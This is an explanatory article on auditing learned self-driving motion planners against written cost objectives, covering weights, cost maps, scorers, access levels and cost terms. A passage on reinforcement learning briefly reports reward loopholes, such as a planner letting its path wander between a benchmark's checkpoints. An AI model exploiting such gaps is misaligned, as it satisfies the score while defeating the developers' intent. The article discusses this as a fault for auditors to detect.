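# Auditing learned motion planners in self-driving vehicles against explicit cost objectives

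## What a motion planner optimises and what an audit asks

A motion planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the vehicle's path and speed over the next few seconds. It determines when to brake for a pedestrian, how much room to leave beside a parked lorry, and whether to overtake or wait. Engineers once wrote a planner's objective by hand, as a list of numerically weighted penalties. Many planners now learn their objective from recordings of human driving or from simulated trial and error, and the result can be a neural network whose objective nobody has written down. An audit compares such a planner's plans with an explicit objective, which is a written set of penalties and rules, with a stated way of combining them, that anyone can use to score a plan. The planner's learned objective is whatever preference over plans its training produced, whether or not anyone can interpret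 it.

### Where the planner sits

A conventional driving system works in four stages. Perception turns signals from cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and other sensors into a description of the scene. Prediction forecasts how other road users will move. Planning picks a course through the predicted scene, and control converts that course into steering, throttle and brake commands. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, divide planning into route planning (which roads to take), behaviour planning (follow, change lane, yield) and trajectory planning (where exactly to be at each moment). Route planning does not use live traffic and is a mature commercial technology, so auditors are interested in the other two.

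*Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Sadat, Ren and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner of this kind, built at Uber. It takes as input the route, the map, the state of the ego vehicle (the one the audited system drives), the detected objects, and several possible futures for each object with their probabilities. It outputs a trajectory, meaning a sequence of planned positions and speeds, for the next ten seconds. The car rarely follows a trajectory to its end. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which a controller turns the trajectory into control actions, the car carries out the first one, and the planner plans again from the car's new position. An error in one plan therefore shifts the starting point of the next.

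The four stages are not always visible. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models in which a single network takes in camera images, navigation commands and the vehicle's own state and outputs a trajectory. Some part of the network still does the planner's job, but there may be no intermediate list of objects or predicted movements that an auditor could inspect.

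### Costs, weights and a cyclist

Many planners with an explicit objective choose by comparison. The planner generates a set of candidate trajectories, computes a cost for each, and takes the cheapest. The cost is a weighted sum:

J(τ) = w₁c₁(τ) + w₂c₂(τ) + … + wₙcₙ(τ)

Here τ is a candidate trajectory. Each cost term c measures one undesirable property of the trajectory, such as closeness to other road users or harsh braking, and each weight w sets how much that property counts.

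The Uber planner has 30 such terms. One penalises the squared distance by which the car intrudes on the safety margin around an obstacle, scaled by the car's speed, so the same intrusion is penalised more at higher speed. Others penalise drifting from the lane centre, following too closely, exceeding the speed limit and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), while distance travelled along the route lowers the cost. The planner discards trajectories beyond the car's physical limits before comparing costs. The difference between such a constraint and a cost matters to an auditor because a large enough gain on one cost term can outweigh a loss on any other, but no gain can make the planner choose a discarded trajectory.

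Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist and has three plans. Plan A stays behind and loses 6 seconds. Plan B passes with the required clearance but crosses the centre line by 0.7 m. Plan C stays in its lane but passes the cyclist with 0.7 m less than the required clearance. The written objective puts a weight of 10 on each metre of clearance shortfall, 4 on each metre of line crossing and 1 on each second of delay.

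| Plan | Clearance shortfall | Line crossing | Delay | Cost with clearance weight 10 | Cost with clearance weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind | 0 | 0 | 6 s | 6 | 6 |
| B: pass over the line | 0 | 0.7 m | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| C: pass within the lane | 0.7 m | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1.4 |

Under the written weights B wins. If training has set the clearance weight to 2, C wins, and the car squeezes past the cyclist.

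The weights set how the planner trades one term against another. With a clearance weight of 10, a metre of missing clearance counts as much as ten seconds of delay. The choice between B and C changes at a clearance weight of 4, where their costs are equal, so planners with weights of 5 and 50 would behave identically here. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight leaves every comparison unchanged. A weight's size also depends on the units, so 0.1 per centimetre of clearance expresses the same preference as 10 per metre. An auditor who reads a small weight as indifference can therefore be badly wrong. In *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (2022), for example, training gave speed and jerk small weights because those terms take large values. The paper acknowledges that the learned weights may not match the importance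 that human drivers give to each term.

### Why developers stopped setting the weights by hand

Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) noted in *Watch This* that most planning systems of the time relied on hand-written cost functions. Those systems included the ones used by successful teams in the DARPA Grand and Urban Challenges, driverless-vehicle races that the US defence research agency held in the 2000s.

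One problem was the labour of tuning costs by hand. The behaviour planner and trajectory planner usually had separate costs, and a change to the first could upset the second. Sadat and colleagues report that engineers spent a very significant part of their time re-tuning both. The number of weights also grows quickly as the costs become more detailed. A cost with 30 terms needs 30 weights, or 90 if lane keeping, left lane changes and right lane changes each have their own set. If every weight can also vary over 21 time steps, there are 1,890, which Sadat and colleagues considered virtually impossible to tune by hand. Learning this larger set from human driving improved the planner, at least in how closely it matched human drivers. Over the first three seconds, the average distance between the planned and the human trajectory fell from 1.99 m with 30 learned weights to 1.50 m with 1,890.

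Hand-made costs could also fail in ways their designers had not foreseen. Wulfmeier and colleagues collected over 25,000 short stretches of driving from 13 people, who drove a modified golf cart on walkways and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, England. They used this data to train three designs of cost map, which scores how undesirable it is to drive in each place, and compared them with the hand-made map already in use on their vehicles. When each map was set strictly enough to reject every colliding path, the hand-made map rejected 44% of the paths people had driven. The best learned map rejected 21%, but another learned map rejected all of them. A one-degree pitch error in one laser scanner filled the hand-made map with obstacles that weren't there. On miscalibrated data, the rejection rate rose to 97% for the hand-made map and 53% for the best learned one.

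The planner in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses a weighted cost function, with whole-number weights from 0 to 10, and uses a language model to adjust those weights to a user's request. An auditor can therefore read the weights of such a planner directly.

### Three ways of learning an objective

Imitation learning trains a planner to reproduce recorded human driving by reducing the average difference between its output and an expert's response to the same situation. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is still the dominant way to train end-to-end planners, according to Rowe and colleagues. The training signal is distance from the human trajectory, which is a poor guide to harm. If the recorded driver took plan B, paths 0.3 m nearer the cyclist and 0.3 m further away are equally wrong, though only the nearer one reduces the clearance. *Beyond Waypoint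 Regression* (2026) cites earlier work in which such losses failed to separate safe alternatives from collision-prone ones. Imitation also suffers from compounding error. Recordings mostly show situations that competent drivers get into, so a planner that drifts out of them has few examples of how to get back, and drifts further.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour a cost or reward function under which that behaviour would be a good choice. (A reward is a cost with its sign reversed.) The maximum-margin method, which Sadat and colleagues used, pushes the weights towards values at which the human trajectory has a lower cost than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is. The maximum-entropy method, which Wulfmeier and colleagues used, makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so that an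 occasional poor choice by the driver does not ruin the fit. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), the two methods performed about equally, and learned costs matched human choices better than manually tuned ones did. An auditor could use a cost function inferred this way, but behaviour does not determine it uniquely. If the other weights are as written, a driver who takes plan B shows only that the clearance weight exceeds 4, and every value above 4 explains the choice equally well.

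Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrations with trial and error. The planner acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for what follows. Training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible over time. Developers do write down an objective here, generally building the reward by hand from sub-objectives such as holding speed, tracking the lane and avoiding collisions, as *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes. Rowe and colleagues trained one planner on a weighted sum of terms such as collisions, leaving the road and comfort. They drew new weights at random for each simulated car and gave them to the planner as an input, so that a single network could drive cautiously or aggressively depending on the weights. They then used that planner as the teacher for a second one, which worked from images.

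Developers often combine these methods, starting with imitation and refining the planner with reinforcement learning. Reading the reward is not enough to establish what the planner has learned, because training favours whatever raises the score, including behaviour the developers did not intend. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a loophole in a Waymo benchmark, whose human-rating score checks a trajectory only at 3 and 5 seconds. A planner trained on that score could let its path wander between checks, so the paper's training reward adds checks at 1, 2 and 4 seconds. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) reports undesired risk tolerance among the known faults of hand-designed rewards. Yang and colleagues add that developers still usually tune the reward weights by hand, and that a combined score can rise because of one easy component while hiding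 trade-offs between safety, progress and comfort.

### The three questions of an audit

An auditor, then, has a written objective on one side and a trained planner on the other, and needs to know:

1. What trade-offs does the planner make?
2. Does its driving satisfy the written terms?
3. Would the tests have revealed it if not?

For the cyclist, the trade-off question is whether the planner treats clearance as if its weight were near 10 or near 2. The network may not contain such a number, in which case the auditor has to infer one from how the planner's choices change as clearance, line crossing and delay vary. To check whether the driving satisfies the terms, the auditor measures the gap the car leaves. A planner can pass one of these checks and fail the other. On a wide road the car can pass with full clearance and without touching the centre line. That plan has zero cost under either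 set of weights, so a planner with a clearance weight of 2 drives faultlessly there, and its wrong weight shows only where the terms conflict. A planner with the right weights can also pass too close to the cyclist if neither A nor B is among the candidates it generates.

Whether a test would expose the fault depends a good deal on the kind of test. An open-loop test compares plans with a recording, and the plans don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle carries out its plans, so later scenes depend on them.

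*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that end-to-end planners handle turns much worse in closed-loop simulation than their benchmark results suggest. Researchers now compare these planners mainly on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from one recorded moment. Its second version adds another plan, made from views rendered near the human driver's position four seconds later. Four leading models succeeded on 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns. When those four and two others were run through 269 turns in three photorealistic closed-loop simulators, the six passed 36% on average, and the best result of any model on any simulator was 68%. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%. NAVSIM's rule for passing was stricter than the simulators' rule, so the difference in rules would tend to understate the gap. Rendering artefacts did not account for the failures.

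The explanation is that the tests cover different states. NAVSIM tests a model only at or near places that the human driver reached, and the model's errors never take it elsewhere. In closed loop, small heading errors mattered. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entry to a junction, three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. The side on which they failed depended on the model. A sideways shift of 5 cm had almost no effect.

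Even in closed-loop testing, an auditor who reads only the overall score can miss differences between planners. Two of the models, garage and WA-JEPA, both score 0.46 on the simulator HUGSIM, but one passes 51% of its turns and the other 68%.

### Auditing the planner and testing the vehicle

Suppose that perception places a cyclist 0.7 m nearer the kerb than she really is. The planner picks a trajectory with full clearance from the reported position, and the car passes her 0.7 m too close. A test of the whole vehicle records a violation. An audit of the planner records none, because it scores the plan against the scene as the planner received it. Both results are correct, since the error that needs repair is in perception and not in the planner. A vehicle can also pass its test with a faulty planner if a separate safety filter replaces the bad plan before the car drives it.

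Sadat and colleagues published figures that help distinguish a planner's errors from errors in its inputs. On 5,500 difficult recorded scenarios, their best planner's trajectories overlapped with another object within three seconds in 0.83% of cases. The rate fell to 0.34% when they excluded objects that perception had missed or that prediction had placed clear of the car, along with vehicles more than 25 m behind, which they assumed would react. Well over half of the overlaps therefore did not count against the planner, given the information it had. The same exclusions lowered a simpler baseline planner's rate only from 3.23% to 2.13%, so most of its overlaps were with objects that perception had detected and prediction had not placed clear of the car.

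To make this separation, the auditor must be able to see the planner's input. Where one network maps camera images directly to a trajectory, the auditor has to supply sensor data for a scene whose contents are already known from another source. Even then, a bad plan may occur because the network misperceived a cyclist or because it gave too little weight to clearance, and the auditor cannot tell which from the trajectory alone.

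## What each planner design lets an auditor inspect

How much an auditor can learn beyond the planned trajectory depends on what the planner computes to produce it and how much of that the developer shares. A planner may compare hundreds of alternative trajectories for each plan, but an auditor who receives only the selected one cannot learn from the others.

### Levels of access

With output access, the auditor supplies a scene and gets back a trajectory. Read access adds the quantities the planner computes along the way, such as candidate trajectories and their costs. Write access lets the auditor change one of those quantities, or a weight, and rerun the planner. Training access covers the network's parameters, the training data and the training code, so the auditor can retrain the planner with one ingredient left out.

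An auditor who reads a number inside the planner can tell that it was there when the planner chose, but has to change it to find out whether the choice depended on it. For example, the auditor can delete a cyclist from the planner's internal description of the scene, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the car still moves out around her. This test works only on some designs.

### Learned weights on named terms

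The Uber planner from 2019 lets an auditor inspect more than most planners do. It first lists the manoeuvres that traffic rules allow at that point (keep lane, change left, change right) and generates trajectories for each by combining speed profiles with sideways offsets from the lane. A numerical optimiser then adjusts the lowest-cost trajectory in small steps to reduce the same cost further, with a penalty for changing the side on which the car passes an obstacle.

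An auditor with read access can inspect every cost term, every weight and every rejected trajectory. The deletion trial is easy because the planner takes a list of objects as input, so removing the cyclist from the list removes her contribution to the total cost. Training updates each weight by multiplying it by a positive number, so a weight that starts positive stays positive. Training can therefore leave the penalty for insufficient clearance too small, but it can't turn that penalty into a reward.

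The weights alone don't determine how the car drives. Sadat and colleagues ran the 30-weight planner with and without the optimiser, keeping the weights the same. Without it, 1.39% of plans in their difficult scenarios overlapped another object within three seconds, and with it 1.02% did. Only the search for a low-cost trajectory had improved, so an auditor needs the candidates and the optimiser's output as well as the list of weights. The list can also be too long to take in. In the version with 1,890 weights, the importance of clearance is a set of 63 numbers, one for each combination of manoeuvre and time step.

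What stays hidden in this design lies upstream: if the detector drops a cyclist because its confidence was low, she never enters the sum.

Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020), in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, dealt with that loss in a planner called P3. Its network takes ten lidar sweeps and a map. For each 0.4 m square around the car, it estimates the probability that a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian will be there, at half-second steps up to five seconds ahead. No threshold removes doubtful objects. The planner then samples trajectories and picks the one with the lowest total cost. Some of its costs concern comfort, traffic rules and progress. The safety cost is:

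f(τ) = Σₜ Σ_c [ w_c · o_c(τ, t, 0) + w_cv · o_c(τ, t, λ) · v(τ, t) ]

Here t runs over the time steps and c over the classes of road user. o_c is the highest probability of finding class c anywhere under the car's outline, λ is a safety margin that widens the outline, and v is the car's speed. The first part penalises probable collisions, and the second penalises speed near places that may be occupied. Cyclists, oncoming vehicles and stationary vehicles each have their own weights, so an auditor can see from the weights how the planner trades a risk to a cyclist against a risk to a parked car.

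An auditor can find oddities in a formula like this by arithmetic, before anyone runs a test. Suppose a cyclist is riding at 5 m/s, and the car's widened outline overlaps her likely position for 10 m of relative travel. A car overtaking at 10 m/s needs two seconds, or four time steps, so the speeds in the second part add up to 4 × 10 = 40. At 7.5 m/s, the pass takes four seconds, or eight steps, and the speeds add up to 8 × 7.5 = 60. If the probability stays constant, a term meant to discourage speed penalizes the slower pass 50% more. Other terms may outweigh this effect, and real probabilities vary, but an auditor with only the trajectories would have little reason to suspect it.

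For the deletion trial in P3, the auditor sets the cyclist probabilities to zero. The probabilities are harder to interpret, because P3 trains its perception and planner together, so the planning error also adjusts the occupancy estimates. A value of 0.8 may reflect both how often a cyclist turns out to be there and what helped the network imitate drivers. The auditor can check this by comparing the probabilities with where road users actually went.

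Biswas, Casas and colleagues (2024), in *QuAD*, avoided the problem by training the occupancy model first, freezing it, and only then fitting the cost weights. Their planner, built at the company Waabi, also reverses the order of work. It generates candidates first and then queries the occupancy model only at points in and around them. Its collision cost is:

w Σₜ (T − t) · (highest occupancy probability under the car at step t)

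T is the number of time steps, so the factor T − t penalizes earlier collisions more heavily. With ten half-second steps, a collision in the first step adds ten times as much to the cost as an equally likely one in the last. An auditor who looked only at the weight w would miss this preference, because the developers built it into the term itself.

An auditor can inspect less about cyclist safety in QuAD than in P3. QuAD's occupancy model estimates whether any road user is at a point, without distinguishing cyclists from lorries, so the planner has no separate weight for cyclists. It also rounds its query points to a 0.5 m grid, which is coarse compared with the 0.7 m difference in clearance between plans B and C in the cyclist example. The rounding cut computing time from about 700 to 250 milliseconds but raised the collision rate from about 1% to 2%.

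### Learned cost maps

Other planners replace the named terms with a map of costs that the network produces directly. The Neural Motion Planner, which Uber researchers first presented in 2019, set the pattern. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, describe a network that takes lidar sweeps and a map and passes them through shared layers into two branches. One branch detects vehicles and forecasts their movement. The other outputs seven grids, one for each half-second step from the present to three seconds ahead, with a cost in every 0.2 m cell. That comes to about two million costs for each plan. The planner samples trajectories that the car could physically follow, adds up the costs of the cells each one passes through, and picks the lowest total:

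C(τ) = Σₜ cₜ(xₜ)

where xₜ is the car's position at step t and cₜ is the grid for that step.

The network learns these costs from human driving, without cost labels. It is trained by the maximum-margin method, with a margin that jumps when a sampled trajectory breaks a traffic rule or hits a vehicle. Its plans collided with another vehicle within three seconds in 0.78% of cases, compared with 1.72% for a network that imitated the human path directly.

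The paper's title describes the planner as interpretable. The evidence given for this is detection accuracy, forecasting accuracy and pictures of cost maps for a few scenes. Whether that is enough depends on what an auditor means by "interpretable".

### Readable is not the same as explained

An objective is readable if an auditor can obtain the numbers that determined the planner's choice. It is explained if the auditor can also identify which features of the scene and which preferences produced those numbers.

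An auditor can read the Neural Motion Planner's cost map as a faithful record of the decision, because the planner uses the map to choose a trajectory. It adds up the map's cells along each candidate trajectory and picks the one with the lowest total, so an auditor with the map and the candidates can repeat the choice exactly.

The total costs alone do not explain how the planner arrived at them. If plan C totals 28 and plan B totals 31, the auditor knows that C won because its total was 3 lower. A missed cyclist, a low weight on clearance or a very high weight on crossing the line could each produce the same two totals. A planner with named terms would at least split each total into clearance, line crossing and delay, so the auditor could rule out some of these causes.

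The maps are also easy to misread as maps of danger. Each trajectory passes through exactly one cell at each time step, so adding 50 to every cell in one step's grid wouldn't change which trajectory the planner chooses. A cell's cost is meaningful only relative to other cells in the same grid. As Sadat and colleagues pointed out in the P3 paper, the planner looks up the cost at the car's centre, not over the whole area the car covers. A cell a metre to the cyclist's right may be empty road, but a car centred there would hit her, so the cell's cost has to account for the car's whole width.

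The detections show which vehicles the network found, but they don't explain the plan, because the cost branch never takes them as input. An auditor can erase a detected vehicle from the output, as in the deletion trial, and the plan will stay the same. The P3 paper warned that such a planner might ignore its own detections, and Biswas and colleagues concluded that side outputs of this kind cannot explain the planner's decisions.

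Retraining experiments by Zeng and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained one version with the detection task but without the rule-violation margin, and another with neither. Collision rates at three seconds were 1.40% and 1.42%, respectively, so learning to detect vehicles made almost no difference to how often the planner's trajectories hit them. Adding the margin to the version with detection lowered the collision rate to 0.78%. Detection did seem to help with traffic rules, where violations fell from 3.85% to 3.26%.

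To find out why a cell has its cost, an auditor has to change the network's input, for instance by removing the cyclist's lidar points and comparing the cost maps before and after. Planners with named cost terms need some of this work too. P3 shows how much the probability that a cyclist is present adds to the cost, but not why the network predicted that probability.

Readability did not seem to make these planners less safe. Biswas and colleagues ran several designs on about 200 simulated motorway scenarios involving cut-ins, merges and blocked lanes. QuAD collided in 2.1% of them, P3 in 6.8% and the Neural Motion Planner in 14.2%. But OccFlow, which also predicts occupancy and chooses among sampled trajectories, collided in 30.5%. A planner whose occupancy map an auditor can read may still drive badly if its occupancy estimates are poor.

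### Cost maps in 2026

Earlier learned cost maps matched human driving less closely than planners that output a path directly. *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, published in October 2026, narrows the gap by scoring only trajectories that the car could follow. On nuScenes, a standard set of recorded drives, its planner's paths were on average 0.71 m from the human path, compared with 2.11 m for ST-P3, an older cost-map planner.

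The planner builds a compact description of the scene from camera images and predicts six possible futures for the whole scene, each with a probability. It generates 512 trajectories in 16 groups, each sharing a rough intention such as slowing down or turning left. The network gives each trajectory a cost between 0 and 100 for each possible future and each time step. For the first second of the plan, the planner uses the cost under the worst of the six futures. After that, it uses the average cost across all six, weighted by their probabilities.

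An auditor with read access can therefore learn more from this map than from the older one. If the car squeezes past the cyclist, the auditor can check whether the plan had a high cost in a future where she swerves, and whether a low probability for that future then reduced the weight of that cost. The rule for combining the futures is written down, so an auditor can replace it and rerun the choice.

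The car follows a blended path rather than any one of the planner's 512 trajectories. Within each group, the planner blends the steering and acceleration commands, giving lower-cost trajectories more weight, and computes the resulting path. It then ranks the groups by the weighted average cost of the trajectories in each blend. Because the planner never scores the blended path itself, it loses some of the faithfulness that made the older map attractive. The weighted average has a correlation of about 0.92 with the cost the network computes directly for the blended path. Oddly, choosing by that direct cost made the plans worse, and the collision rate rose from 0.07% to 0.15%.

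The paper also tests whether the costs rank trajectories sensibly, by comparing a candidate that collides or leaves the road with one from the same scene that does neither. The unsafe candidate had the higher cost 86% of the time on nuScenes, but only 63% of the time on 465 recorded drives from Germany, which the network had not trained on. Guessing would give 50%. An auditor who checked the map only on familiar data would greatly overestimate how well it ranks trajectories.

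A map that orders candidates better does not guarantee better plans. One variant's training margin depended only on collisions and road departures, not on distance from the human path. On the German drives, this variant ordered the candidates slightly better than the full version, at 66%, but its chosen plans collided in 1.48% of cases, compared with 0.68% for the full version. An auditor can therefore use the ordering measure to check the map, but still has to score the plans.

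Write access is the strongest feature of this design. The paper gives a formula for overriding a cost from outside:

new cost = (1 − E) × learned cost + E × 100

where E is a penalty between 0 and 1 that can differ for each trajectory and time step. The developers meant it for signals such as a red light reported by roadside equipment. An auditor could use it as a probe, by raising E step by step for trajectories that pass within the required clearance of the cyclist until the car chooses another plan. With a learned cost of 20, setting E to 0.5 gives 60. The size of the penalty needed measures how strongly the planner preferred the close pass, though not why it did.

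The probe works only if the planner has an alternative plan to choose. In the paper's red-light example, every candidate plan from SparseDrive, a competing planner, entered the junction, so changing the scores could not have produced a legal plan.

### Learned scorers over candidate trajectories

Many recent planners use one part of the network to propose trajectories and another to rate them. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes one such planner, DrivoR, developed at the car-parts company Valeo. DrivoR compresses the images from four cameras into 64 vectors that summarise the scene, and a decoder turns these into candidate trajectories. A scorer then predicts six sub-scores for each finished trajectory, covering collisions, staying on the road, driving in the correct direction, near-misses, comfort and progress. The planner combines these and drives the trajectory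 with the highest combined score.

The scorer receives only the trajectory's positions and headings and the scene summary, not the internal features that led the first decoder to propose that trajectory. An auditor can therefore give the scorer any trajectory, such as plan B with the gap widened 10 cm at a time, and record how each sub-score responds. The auditor can also adjust the sub-score weights without retraining, for example by raising the weight on progress to see which other sub-scores fall for the trajectory the car chooses.

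An auditor can also check each sub-score against a correct value. During training, a program with full knowledge of the recorded scene computed the six values for every candidate, and the scorer learned to predict them. An auditor with annotated recordings can run the same program and measure the error in each prediction. The values in a cost map can't be checked this way, because a cost of 28 in the Neural Motion Planner, for example, doesn't estimate anything outside the planner.

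A preference can still be hidden in the predictions or in the choice of sub-scores. If the scorer systematically rates tight passes as free of near-misses, the planner will behave as though clearance had a low weight, whatever the written weights are. The sub-scores come from the NAVSIM benchmark, and none of them directly measures passing clearance, so a car could leave the cyclist less room than the written objective requires without losing points.

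Third, an auditor can inspect the candidates themselves. Training corrects only the candidate nearest to the human path, which encourages variety. Kirby and colleagues also describe an optional second target, made by compressing a longer stretch of the human's drive into the planning time, which pushes the candidates to travel farther in that time. A planner trained that way might rarely propose waiting behind the cyclist, and inspecting the sub-score weights would not reveal this. The auditor has to count how often the candidates include a safe, slow one.

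DrivoR's best version scored 94.6 on the first edition of NAVSIM, where recorded human driving scored 94.8. But its scorer had learned to predict the measures that NAVSIM uses, so the result mostly reflects how well it learned them. In an earlier comparison in the same paper, DrivoR completed 49.8% of the route on average in closed loop on HUGSIM.

### Planners that output a trajectory directly

Some networks produce a trajectory without rating alternatives. UniAD, from 2023, trains detection, tracking and mapping alongside planning and outputs the car's future positions. A diffusion planner starts from random numbers and repeatedly removes noise until a plausible trajectory is left, so different starting numbers can give different plans. Large vision-language models can also generate trajectories directly. Direct output is still common, and on nuScenes the best such planners match the October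 2026 cost map. SparseDrive's larger version had a collision rate of 0.06% there, against 0.07% for the cost map and 0.17% for UniAD.

An auditor can read the trajectory and any side outputs, but there is no cost to read, no cost weight to change and no list of rejected plans. The auditor should treat the side outputs with the same suspicion as the Neural Motion Planner's detections and test whether changing them changes the plan.

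Even a model that generates several trajectories may not rank them. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* tested Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with 10 billion parameters, and found that the released version provides no cost, confidence or likelihood for the trajectories it samples. The researchers used the first sample as the plan. They also drew 16 samples for each scene to see how far apart they were, and an auditor can do something similar. If 12 of 16 samples squeeze past a cyclist and 4 wait behind her, the auditor has an estimate of how often the model does each. But these frequencies are not costs, and they don't show how much worse the model rates waiting than passing, or whether another half metre of road would change the split.

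The auditor's remaining option is to change the input by moving the cyclist 10 cm at a time in a simulated scene and recording when the plan switches. This is slow, but it requires access only to the planner's output.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

A planner trained by reinforcement learning is usually a policy, a network that maps the current situation directly to an action or a short trajectory. While driving, it may look just like a direct-output planner, but an auditor may be able to obtain the reward function and read what training encouraged.

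The car doesn't use the reward when it drives, so changing the reward after training has no effect until somebody retrains the policy. In the cost-based designs above, by contrast, raising a weight changes the next plan. The reward is therefore evidence about the training but not about any particular decision.

Many reinforcement learning methods also train a second network to estimate the total future reward from a given situation. If the developer keeps this network, an auditor with read access can compare its estimates for waiting behind the cyclist and for passing her. The network normally gives one combined number, so it has the same weakness as a cost map. Its estimates of the policy's future reward can also be wrong, which the auditor can check by running the simulation forward.

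Some developers, including Rowe and colleagues, train a camera network to copy such a policy. The network in the car then learns only from the examples of a teacher that was trained on the reward and given the exact positions of other road users. If the car passes too close to someone, the reward may have been badly written, the teacher may have learned it badly, or the camera network may have copied the teacher badly. An auditor with access to both networks can test them in the same simulated scene. If the teacher leaves enough room and the camera network doesn't, the fault arose in the copying or in perception.

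Rowe and colleagues' teacher takes its reward weights as an input, so an auditor can raise the weight on collisions and check whether the gap widens. If it doesn't, the policy has not learned to respond to that weight.

### Matching the audit to the design

Few recent planners in research on driving from camera images have named cost terms, though some still do, such as the 2026 planner whose weights a language model adjusts. Most new designs choose among scored candidates, output a trajectory directly, or use reinforcement learning, and many combine these approaches. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of the particular planner's intermediate quantities before choosing an audit method, rather than rely on the name of its design family.

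An auditor can score the finished plan of any design against the written objective with access only to the planner's output. The table lists the further steps each design allows.

| Design | Access needed | Audit steps possible |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights on named terms | Read, for terms, weights and candidates; write, to change them | Compare the weights with the written ones; split a plan's cost by term; delete a road user or change a weight and replan |
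| Learned cost map | Read, for the map and candidates; write, to add penalties | Repeat the choice; measure how often unsafe candidates cost more than safe ones; add a penalty until the plan changes |
| Learned scorer over candidates | Read, for candidates and sub-scores; write, to change weights or submit trajectories | Check sub-scores against computed values; look for missing safe candidates; vary one property of a trajectory and record the response |
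| Direct trajectory output | Output | Sample repeatedly and count the kinds of plan; alter the scene until the plan switches |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | Training, for the reward; read, for value estimates and any teacher; write, where reward weights are an input | Compare the reward with the written objective; run teacher and camera network in the same scene; change the input weights |

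## Writing the explicit cost terms

To score a plan, the auditor has to break "drives safely" into terms that a computer can calculate. The auditor must decide what each term measures, in what unit and from what data, and then choose a rule for combining the terms.

### From a phrase to a number

A speed limit can be written as a cost term in several ways. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method they used at the driverless-car company nuTonomy. They treat a rule as a function that gives every outcome a number, with zero for full compliance and larger numbers for worse breaches. For a limit of 45 km/h, they consider a rule that gives 1 for any speeding, one that counts the seconds above the limit, and one that multiplies those seconds by the largest excess speed.

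Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h, and one plan holds 46 km/h for 10 seconds while another holds 70 km/h for 2 seconds. A yes-or-no rule gives both plans a penalty of 1. Counting the seconds spent speeding gives 10 and 2, so the 70 km/h plan looks better. Multiplying those seconds by the excess speed in km/h gives 10 and 50, so it looks much worse. All three are reasonable readings of "obey the speed limit", so the objective is incomplete until the auditor specifies which one applies.

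The table lists a workable form for each of the usual terms.

| Term | What it measures | Unit | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Whether the car's outline overlaps another object's, and how hard they hit | Yes/no; m/s or joules | Size, position and heading of every object over time; a rule for fault |
| Time to collision | Shortfall below a minimum time to contact, if both keep their present motion | s | As above, plus velocities |
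| Following distance | Shortfall below the required gap to the vehicle ahead | m | Gap, both speeds, assumed response time and braking |
| Passing clearance | Shortfall below the required sideways gap | m | Both outlines; the required gap |
| Drivable area | How far any corner of the car leaves the road surface | m | Map; the car's outline |
| Traffic rules | Size or duration of the breach | Depends on the rule | Map, speed limits, signal states |
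| Comfort | Acceleration and jerk above set limits | m/s², m/s³ | Finely sampled motion |
| Progress | Distance covered along the route, often relative to a reference | m or a ratio | Route; a reference plan |

The auditor also has to decide which motion to score, because the car's controller follows a planned trajectory only approximately. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, therefore runs each four-second plan through a simulated controller and a simple model of a steered vehicle in steps of 0.1 seconds, and scores the resulting motion. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), this produces 41 states per plan.

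The choice matters most for comfort. If one planned position is 1 cm out of line, calculating acceleration and jerk directly from positions 0.1 seconds apart gives errors of 2 m/s² and 30 m/s³. Passengers wouldn't feel the 1 cm deviation because the controller would smooth it out.

### Collision, time to collision and clearance

The simplest collision term checks at each time step whether the car's outline overlaps another object's. This yes-or-no check is enough to reject a plan, but it can't rank two plans that both end in a crash. For that case, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so this term strongly favours braking before an unavoidable impact.

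A collision term also needs a rule about fault. In one simulation, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards a car travelling at 9.5 m/s. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed about 12.9 m to stop. When the objective treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that path gave it more room to slow down. When the objective treated collisions caused by the car as worse than those caused by others, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

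NAVSIM similarly ignores certain collisions for which the planner is not to blame, such as those that happen while the car is standing still. An auditor should record every collision and store the judgement about fault separately, so that a reader who disagrees with the fault rule can redo the count.

Time to collision gives a warning before any contact. For two road users in line, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car at 10 m/s that is 20 m behind a cyclist riding at 5 m/s has a time to collision of 4 seconds. NAVSIM scores this term as pass or fail, and a plan fails if the time drops below a threshold at any step. Users can change the thresholds, so an auditor should record the threshold values and the version of the scoring code.

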